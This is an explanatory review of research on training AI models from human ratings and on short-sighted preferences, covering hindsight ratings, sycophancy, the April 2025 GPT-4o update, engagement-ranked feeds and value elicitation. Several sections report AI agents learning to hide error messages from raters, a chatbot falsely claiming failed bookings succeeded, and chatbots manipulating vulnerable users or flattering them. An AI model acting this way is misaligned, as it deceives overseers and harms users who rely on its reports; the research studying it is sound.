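A chatbot trained with partial hindsight led a customer to overpay for a dishwasher. She wanted adjustable racks at the lowest price. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, while the information on option C, at $584, didn't mention them. The chatbot mentioned only option A, so she bought it, for a score of 0.81 (the $770 she could have paid divided by the $950 she did). She got what she needed and had no way to know that she had overpaid. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to partial hindsight, in which the customer learns nothing about the options she turned down.

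Many consequences also take longer to arrive than the discovery that a television lacks 8K. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N further steps of what happens, the comparison between two ways of advising people can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. Suppose each day is worth between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so that a whole future is worth at most 100. After 30 days of hindsight, the error could still be as large as 73. After a year, it could be no larger than 2.5. That is a worst case, but it suggests that a month is not very long to wait before judging advice about a career or a marriage.

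The simulator in the shopping task also had a table of the right answers. No such table exists for marriages, and a simulated marriage might just repeat descriptions of real ones from the language model's training data. Liang and colleagues accept that long, complicated chains of events will need more adaptive simulation. They also trained models far smaller than the leading assistants, and those larger models might mislead people less often or more skilfully.

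Short-sighted preferences are even harder to handle, because hindsight changes both what the rater knows and when they judge. Hindsight therefore can't determine whether to train on the man's verdict at midnight or his verdict the next morning.

Hindsight ratings also can't help when the user never learns the outcome, as with the woman in Oslo. A simulator could show her a predicted outcome for her beetle, but she couldn't find out if the prediction was wrong.

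### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also be mistaken about what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while a human rater reads the log. The agent can keep error messages out of the log by adding a short instruction to a command.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the rater, a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, and not attempting it is worth 0. A rater who finds nothing in the log about the installation has to guess whether the agent hid an error or never tried. If the rater thinks these are equally likely, the log looks like

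$$0.5\times(-6)+0.5\times 0=-3$$

which is better than the −5 for an honest error message, so training will teach the agent to hide its errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to be so suspicious that they put the chance of a hidden error above five in six.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better than the best possible agent would, and it makes the rater overestimate its work more than the best agent would. They also describe a less sinister fault, overjustification, where the agent does worse work in order to show that it did something. If a rater tends to assume that a short log means the agent skipped the job, the agent will learn to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

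They prove that if training settles on behaviour that looks best to the rater but isn't, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, then the trained behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that the same events always look the same to the rater.

One remedy is to give the training system a description of what the rater believes on seeing each log. In four small tests with a simulated rater, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so comparing logs can't reveal how much the rater would mind that.

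Liang and colleagues point out that this analysis stops when the interaction ends. A rater who had read the complete log could still be wrong about whether the software will crash next month, so showing raters more of the work doesn't remove the need for hindsight.

### Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Companies have commercial reasons to train on feedback from users rather than paid raters, because it is free and reflects what each user likes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this might do by training Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

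In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a trip and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to give negative feedback when told about it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began claiming that the bookings had gone through. This is the same problem as the hidden installation error, except that here the user will later arrive at the airport without a ticket.

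The researchers tried to prevent this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The researchers also mixed in ordinary safety training data, which improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data.

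Another experiment simulated people asking a chatbot for help with problems such as drug use. Only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging the habit. The chatbot learned to encourage the habit in those users and continued to give everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, presumably because the tests included nobody who resembled the 2%.

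The experiment most relevant to short-sighted preferences involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it. Users gave their ratings after acting on the advice but before any harm occurred, so the chatbot was in a sense learning from outcomes, but only from the immediate ones.

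Williams and colleagues concede that this last setting is unrealistic. All their users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance which ones would reward bad advice, so we can't infer from the results how many real users would. The results do suggest that a small number could be enough. The researchers found similar behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which used human evaluators and found that RLHF can teach models to mislead people about whether answers to factual and programming questions are correct.

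### How ratings can encourage sycophancy

Researchers use the word sycophancy for behaviour such as agreeing with users' mistakes to win their approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user said they didn't think a correct answer was right, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

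To see whether human raters were responsible, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from an existing set of human comparisons for 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that they would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points.

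A modest bias in the ratings can become a large one in the trained model. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each answer y a probability

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where π₀ is the original probability and r is the reward model's score. Suppose half of a model's answers originally agree with the user, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a disagreeing one 56% of the time. The gap between their scores is then ln(56/44), or about 0.24. If λ is 1, the trained model will agree with the user 56% of the time, just as the raters would like. If λ is 0.1, it will agree about 92% of the time.

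*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process in general. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether training makes a model more agreeable depends on how agreement and the learned reward vary together among the answers the model already gives. To a first approximation, agreement increases if the agreeing answers have a higher average learned reward. As a remedy, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes finding the model closest to the trained one that agrees with users no more than the model did before training.

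That would stop training from adding to the problem, but it might not make the reward model better at identifying true answers. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that also explained the mistake, but for the most difficult misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions became harder. These raters weren't the people who had voiced the misconceptions, and someone who held one might be harder to persuade.

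Human ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before it began. When they instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, have since looked for the source of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every post-trained version did. Post-training includes learning to imitate example answers as well as learning from preferences, so this result narrows down the source but doesn't show that ratings are the cause.

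It is also unclear how users perceive sycophantic answers. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, count five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticize the research for not examining users' perceptions. Some users may notice the flattery and discount it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

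The update combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI thought these ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the effects worse.

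Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted their reaction over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was a weak check on a model trained to please them. OpenAI says it judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users' ratings had pushed the model towards flattery, more ratings from users were unlikely to reveal the problem. The people in Liang and colleagues' study likewise rated both chatbots about the same until they learned what they had bought.

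The episode suggests, but doesn't prove, that thumbs-up data causes sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own training, and the explanation fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation five months earlier.

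OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but it would help less with flattery that they still enjoy a year later.

### Learning from what happens next

Some researchers have looked for later evidence in the conversation itself. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet and then has to repeat the instruction. The method runs the model again with the repeated instruction added to its input. Words in the original answer that become less probable were probably part of the mistake, so training makes the model less likely to use them when it first answers.

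This method needs no ratings, and it works well for mistakes that users notice straight away. But the shopper who has just been told that a television has 8K will say thank you, and if she complains, she will do so a week later, to the shop. The method could also teach a model to give in, because users sometimes object to correct answers. A model that treats every objection as evidence of a mistake could learn the behaviour that Yao and colleagues measured.

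*ReLiveGym* (2026) instead uses the outcomes of real events, which it replays to AI agents over several simulated weeks. In one version, the agent receives a daily record of its commitments, how events turned out and how many false alarms it had raised. In another, three agents start together. Each day, only the commitments of the agent with the best record so far count, and the researchers drop weaker agents on the second and seventh days.

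An agent can't improve this kind of record by pleasing people. However, the record requires events whose outcomes are known within weeks and an agreed way to score them. A good score shows that the agent did its task, but not that anyone's life went better. Neither version retrains the underlying model.

An advantage of scoring outcomes directly, rather than using hindsight ratings, is that the user doesn't have to find out what happened. If biologists counted the beetles on the island two years after the woman in Oslo made her donation, their count could correct an assistant that had recommended the wrong scheme, even if she never heard about it. But someone would have to pay the biologists, and by then the assistant would have been giving other donors the same advice for two years.

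## Evidence from feeds and assistants in use

The training experiments described so far used simulated users, or people shopping for televisions they didn't need. Social media feeds and chat assistants have hundreds of millions of real users, so they provide more realistic evidence, but it is harder to identify causes. Researchers have studied feeds for longer than assistants. Many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, such as how likely someone is to reply to a post or linger over it. These platforms treat engagement as a revealed preference for similar posts.

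### Two selves sharing one account

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host. A guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

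In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self benefits from the items for a while, but after that every further item is a waste of time.

Write v for the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested, and W for the value of what the user could have done instead. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness". If the user visits at all, the expected number of items in a session is

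$$\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the session's expected value to the reflective self is

$$\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers those the user went on to consume anyway. These extra items make the session longer but less valuable. With v at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
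|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A platform that measured only session length would seem to improve until p reached about 0.91 and sessions reached 20 items. Beyond that point, a visit would do the user more harm than good, so they would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user zero net benefit.

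Sessions can also get longer because the content is better. If p is 0 and q rises to about 0.947, a session again lasts 19 items, but it is worth 19 to the user instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length.

Reducing moreishness doesn't always help, because moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If v is 2 + p, the user does best when p is about 0.68. Sessions then last about 12 items and are worth 14.7, compared with 10 for content with no moreishness. But the longest sessions, of about 30 items, are still worth nothing.

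The platform in this model makes its mistake even though it aims to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that rearranged a feed for the user's benefit would make the same mistake if its only information were the user's behaviour.

The model assumes, without argument, that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, so the man who resolved at breakfast to go to bed on time really prefers to do that. It also assumes that users can estimate how much a visit will be worth overall. Someone who wrongly expected to stop in time would keep visiting when p was 0.95, even though each visit would leave them worse off by 9.

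### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

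The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the latest ones, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | 0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | 0.12 |
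| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted more such tweets (all tweets) | 0.06 |
| Reader wanted more such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but the ranking did worst with politics, where it chose angrier tweets that people said they wanted less. In internal tests at Twitter, the ranking had increased the time people spent on the platform, and Milli and colleagues conclude that it served revealed preferences better than stated ones.

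The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and partisanship than the ranked feed and more happiness. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

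These stated preferences were also immediate ratings. Someone who says no to every tweet from the other party may be making a considered choice, or may not know what they are missing. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) adds that people often can't explain their preferences. They may know one plate of nachos is better than another without knowing how they decided. It recommends that platforms use people's reports alongside other evidence, such as what people search for and how quickly they interact with content.

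The audit measured what people felt right after reading a tweet. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed the ranking for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between political groups. Those experiments couldn't detect whether people write angrier posts because the ranking rewards them. The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The third feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had selected.

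### Recommending what people wish they preferred

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one set of recommendations around people's actual preferences and another around their ideal preferences, meaning what they would ideally want. In an experiment with 6,488 people, the recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off, thought their time was better spent and were willing to pay more for the service.

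This experiment is better evidence than the audit that the choice of target matters, because it changed the target and measured how people felt about the result. It suggests that a company judging the two systems by clicks would have picked the one that left people feeling worse off. But people may feel better off without being so, as when someone feels virtuous because an app recommended a documentary but doesn't watch it.

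### Paying people to use social media less

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues, tested whether people are worse off when they use a platform less, as they should be if engagement reliably measures welfare. From nearly 1,700 American Facebook users, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, and the group spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

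After the month without Facebook, participants used it less than the comparison group and put a lower price on it. They may have learned that they missed it less than they had expected, in which case their earlier preference was partly ill-informed. They may also just have lost the habit. The small gain in well-being doesn't show that leaving was better for everyone. Someone who wants to use Facebook to follow an election may reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to do so.

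*Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, tested for short-sightedness more directly in an experiment with about 2,000 Android users. Some received payments for cutting their screen time and kept using their phones less after the payments ended, which suggests that the apps were habit-forming. Others received a tool for limiting their own future use. It reduced their time on social media and similar apps by about 16%, even though nobody paid them to use it. People with no self-control problems would have had little reason to set such limits.

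Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate assumes that what people want in advance is the right standard, just as Kleinberg and colleagues favour the reflective self. The experiment is still useful without that assumption, because people chose their own limits in advance.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

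Chat assistants pose a similar problem, but they can also tell people what to believe and write their messages for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They had Claude models classify the conversations so that nobody had to read private messages.

They looked for three risks: that people would form distorted beliefs, hand their value judgements over to the AI, or let it direct actions that didn't fit their own values. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or did next. In a severe case of distorted beliefs, for example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them.

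Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

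In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. In about 0.048% of conversations, people had adopted distorted beliefs, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, people had taken actions that didn't fit their values. For example, some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say that the words hadn't felt like their own. The researchers found no such cases of distorted value judgements in this sample, but people who regret a judgement may never return to tell Claude.

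The classifications were approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and the 95% includes any cases that the model rated severe and a human rated moderate. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

### Which of these conversations people liked

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true in every subject area, so it wasn't just because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding sessions.

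Approval also stayed above average when people had already adopted distorted beliefs, but it was well below average when their value judgements or actions had already gone wrong. People who believe a false conspiracy theory usually don't know it is false, so they have no reason to complain, while someone who has just ruined a relationship with a message Claude wrote may have good reason to complain.

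This difference partly reflects how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised a distorted action because the user had expressed regret, and users who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. If someone sent a bad message and never regretted it, the researchers would probably have missed the case. So we can't conclude from the ratings that people generally disapprove when AI leads them to act against their values. The ratings fit the simpler explanation that people disapprove when they notice, as the shoppers did when they learned that their televisions lacked 8K.

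Sharma and colleagues note that each rating applied to a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. They also say that people may really want to defer to an AI. A woman who asks Claude to word an awkward apology and gives it a thumbs-up may have got the help she needed. The classifier could still rate the conversation as having moderate potential if she regularly asked Claude what to do about important matters.

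Signs of potential harm became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the increase was gradual, and the researchers couldn't identify the cause. For example, people might have become more willing to confide in Claude, or they might have had fewer technical failures to complain about as the models improved.

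### What a reward model does with these answers

If people like these conversations, a reward model trained on human preferences might favour them too. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations designed to elicit answers such as a direct moral verdict, and kept the 360 that worked best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and another Claude model judged which answers supported disempowerment.

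The researchers then had the reward model pick the best answer from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering answers among its picks would have risen with group size if the model favoured them and fallen if it disfavoured them, but the share changed little.

For comparison, suppose half of the answers to every question are disempowering. A reward model that always avoided them would choose one only when every answer in the group was disempowering, which would happen 25% of the time with two answers and 3% of the time with five. The real reward model left disempowering answers about as common as before, though better ones were often available.

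Anthropic's reward model didn't show the preference that seemed to appear in users' thumbs ratings, but it didn't correct for it either. The test used artificial conversations, and the researchers found that their grader was noisy. It sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added that the user knew best. An assistant could learn to add that phrase without giving the user any more control.

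### Trials of advice, companionship and flattery

Randomised trials can show more clearly whether talking to an AI changes people's lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues studied 2,302 people in Britain. Some spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no different from that of people who had only chatted casually with the AI.

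The advice may have been harmless but too minor to matter, or it may have helped some people and harmed others. It may also be unreasonable to expect 20 minutes of advice on any topic to make people measurably happier. The result still matters for developers, because they could easily mistake a high rate of people following advice for success.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied AI companionship in several trials with 3,532 people. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first but less over time, even as they grew more attached and more interested in having AI companions in future. A month of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social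 health. This resembles the model of the two selves, because people wanted more of something they were enjoying less.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, and assigned whether each person used text or voice and what they talked about. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less with other people. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have talked to it more.

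De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that talking with an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking with another person. Loneliness also fell among some participants they followed for a week. This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' result, since a person can feel less lonely after each conversation without having a better social life a month later.

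Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effects of sycophantic advice in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in the 2025 version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

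In these experiments, the answers that won people's approval also changed what they wanted to do about the conflict. But not every relationship is worth repairing, and the experiments measured only people's intentions, so they don't show whether people still had their friends a year later.

### Asking for truth and choosing errors

People's stated preferences for AI seem to rule out flattery. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed written survey responses from 1,500 people in 75 countries on how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and 18% objected to an AI that pushed opinions on its users. By contrast, many Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study asked for moral verdicts and seldom disputed them.

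The people in the survey had also talked to AI models and chosen between their answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of these conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and these two users may not have been among those who asked for truthfulness. But the cases show how training on choices could go against a preference that people state sincerely. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors, so a user would have had to look them up to notice them. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics did catch the AI making things up, while another dismissed accurate answers about covid vaccines as propaganda.

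Asking people what they want may not be enough either, because they don't always know the downsides. Many of those surveyed wanted an AI that was friendly or understanding. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warmer makes them less accurate. Someone who asks for both warmth and truth may not know about this tradeoff. If they would give up the warmth once they knew, their preference for it is ill-informed.

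### Whether alignment is to blame

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that current alignment methods in general mistake what people like at the moment for a good guide to what will benefit them over time. An assistant trained this way may provide quick answers, comfort and confidence, while its users gradually lose skills, friendships or trust in their own judgement. The researchers say written principles don't solve the problem, because developers still mostly apply them to single answers.

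They support this with a review of other research. In a year-long study, for example, AI at first made cancer specialists more productive, but their expertise gradually declined. Other studies link AI use to weaker learning, social withdrawal and emotional dependence.

The review also includes evidence of benefits. Well-designed tutoring systems have improved learning, people have gained confidence by practising difficult conversations with an AI, and AI companions have improved the well-being of some people who already had friends. Denton and colleagues accept that alignment isn't the only cause of the harms they describe, and they don't want to give up short-term usefulness altogether.

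They are right that an immediate rating can't measure what happens a year later. But much of their evidence concerns the effects of using AI, not of training it on preferences. An AI system trained only on confirmed diagnoses might also erode a cancer specialist's expertise, because she would get less practice. Before we can blame preference-based training, we need studies that change how a system is trained, or at least change a behaviour that such training encourages.

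| Study | What the researchers varied | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment | Whether training used immediate or hindsight ratings | Training on immediate ratings led people to make worse purchases |
| Khambatta and colleagues | Whether recommendations followed actual or ideal preferences | The target affected how well off people felt |
| Milli and colleagues | How a feed chose tweets | Engagement ranking gave people angrier tweets and lowered their opinion of the other side |
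| Cheng and colleagues | How much the AI took the user's side | Sycophancy made people less willing to repair a relationship |
| Kirk and colleagues | How strongly the AI sought a relationship | Relationship-seeking increased attachment |
| Allcott and colleagues' Facebook experiment | Whether people used Facebook | Giving up Facebook slightly improved well-being |
| Sharma and colleagues | Nothing | Users approved of risky conversations more than average |

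Only the shopping experiment shows preference-based training of an assistant leaving real people worse off, and they lost part of a small pretend purchase. Other evidence links such training to harm indirectly. Earlier experiments suggest that training on approval can encourage sycophancy, and Cheng and colleagues show that sycophancy affects how people handle conflicts, but no one has followed the same people from the training through to its effects. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update doesn't establish the link either, because the company changed several things at once and didn't measure what happened to its users afterwards.

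The history of feeds suggests that measuring outcomes over a longer period won't be enough if developers measure the wrong ones. Denton and colleagues note that platforms moved from counting clicks to counting how many users came back, which they took as a sign of long-term value. In the model of the two selves, a user keeps coming back as long as a visit is worth more than staying away. With p at 0.9, the user still returns even though each visit is worth 1 to them when it could have been worth 10.

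An AI company could test the argument directly by training two copies of an assistant, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given a month later. It could randomly assign thousands of willing users to one copy or the other and ask them after a year about their health, work and friendships. If both groups were doing equally well, it would be hard to blame immediate ratings for much of the harm.

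## Estimating what a person would want if informed

A company that wants to satisfy users' informed preferences has to estimate them, because it can't wait a year after every conversation to find out whether the user still approves of the advice. It could give people the relevant facts and ask again, or ask which of their own wants they endorse. It could also have a model predict what they would say if they knew more, or even if they were far more knowledgeable and intelligent than anyone alive.

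### Informing people before asking them

If somebody tells the woman in Oslo that the conservation scheme would wipe out her beetle, she will probably stop supporting it. She can report her own reaction, so nobody has to guess it.

Deliberative polls apply this idea to whole populations. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and survey them again. The second survey estimates what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity.

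New information can change what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) mention their earlier finding that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting the theories changes the preferences. But when people change their minds after a weekend of briefings and discussion, the facts may not be the reason. Suppose support for a carbon tax rises from 40% to 55% over the weekend. Some people may have learned something, while others may have followed a confident neighbour. The organisers could give another group only the briefing papers. If support in that group rose from 40% to 50%, the papers would account for about 10 of the 15 points.

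That still wouldn't show that the papers were fair. Somebody has to choose the facts and the experts. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that choosing experts in advance keeps the process from recognising new expertise. For example, a briefing on abortion by doctors and lawyers might leave out what women who have considered having an abortion could add.

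An AI assistant could inform people more cheaply and answer each person's own questions. But it may simply affirm their plans, as the AI usually did in Maier and colleagues' charity experiment.

### Preferences about preferences

The man who watches television at midnight already has the facts, so informing him won't help. We could instead ask whether he wants to be someone who stays up for another episode. His answer would express a preference about his own preferences, like a smoker's wish that he didn't want to smoke. Khambatta and colleagues used similar answers to base recommendations on people's ideal preferences.

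However, a preference about a preference can also rest on a mistake or social pressure. A woman might wish she didn't enjoy romance novels, but only because her colleagues sneer at them. If an assistant took her wish as final, it would help the colleagues more than it helped her.

Researchers have tried to improve on raw preferences by correcting for bias, excluding choices made under addiction or asking about preferences over preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that each of these corrections needs a judgement from outside the theory, such as what counts as full information. A ranking also omits the reasons behind it. Someone who puts their career before their relationships has the same ranking whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure.

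Edelman and colleagues therefore want AI systems to use "thick" models of value, which represent what a person cares about along with its justification and social meaning. These models would leave people free to hold different values but restrict what counts as a value, for example by excluding things people want only as a means, such as wealth. If a user asked for help with healthy living, an assistant using a thick model might ask what the user values about being healthy. The answer could be the joy of physical activity rather than better test results.

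This would help with many ill-informed preferences, because an assistant given the reason for a request can detect when the request won't serve it. It is less clear that a system could reliably tell a value from a habit or a pose. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues built one of those examples with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. Another is about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and the third is about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

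GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If a participant gave a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good the rule was meant to protect, or what the participant had paid attention to in a similar choice they had made. GPT-4 turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when making that kind of choice. According to Edelman and colleagues, some people who first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion ended up with cards about helping the girl consult mentors she trusted. In all, 97% of participants arrived at a card.

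GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and judged whether the person had become wiser. "Wiser" meant that the new value clarified what had really mattered in the old one, or balanced it with something else important. The researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one wherever a majority agreed that the person had become wiser. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

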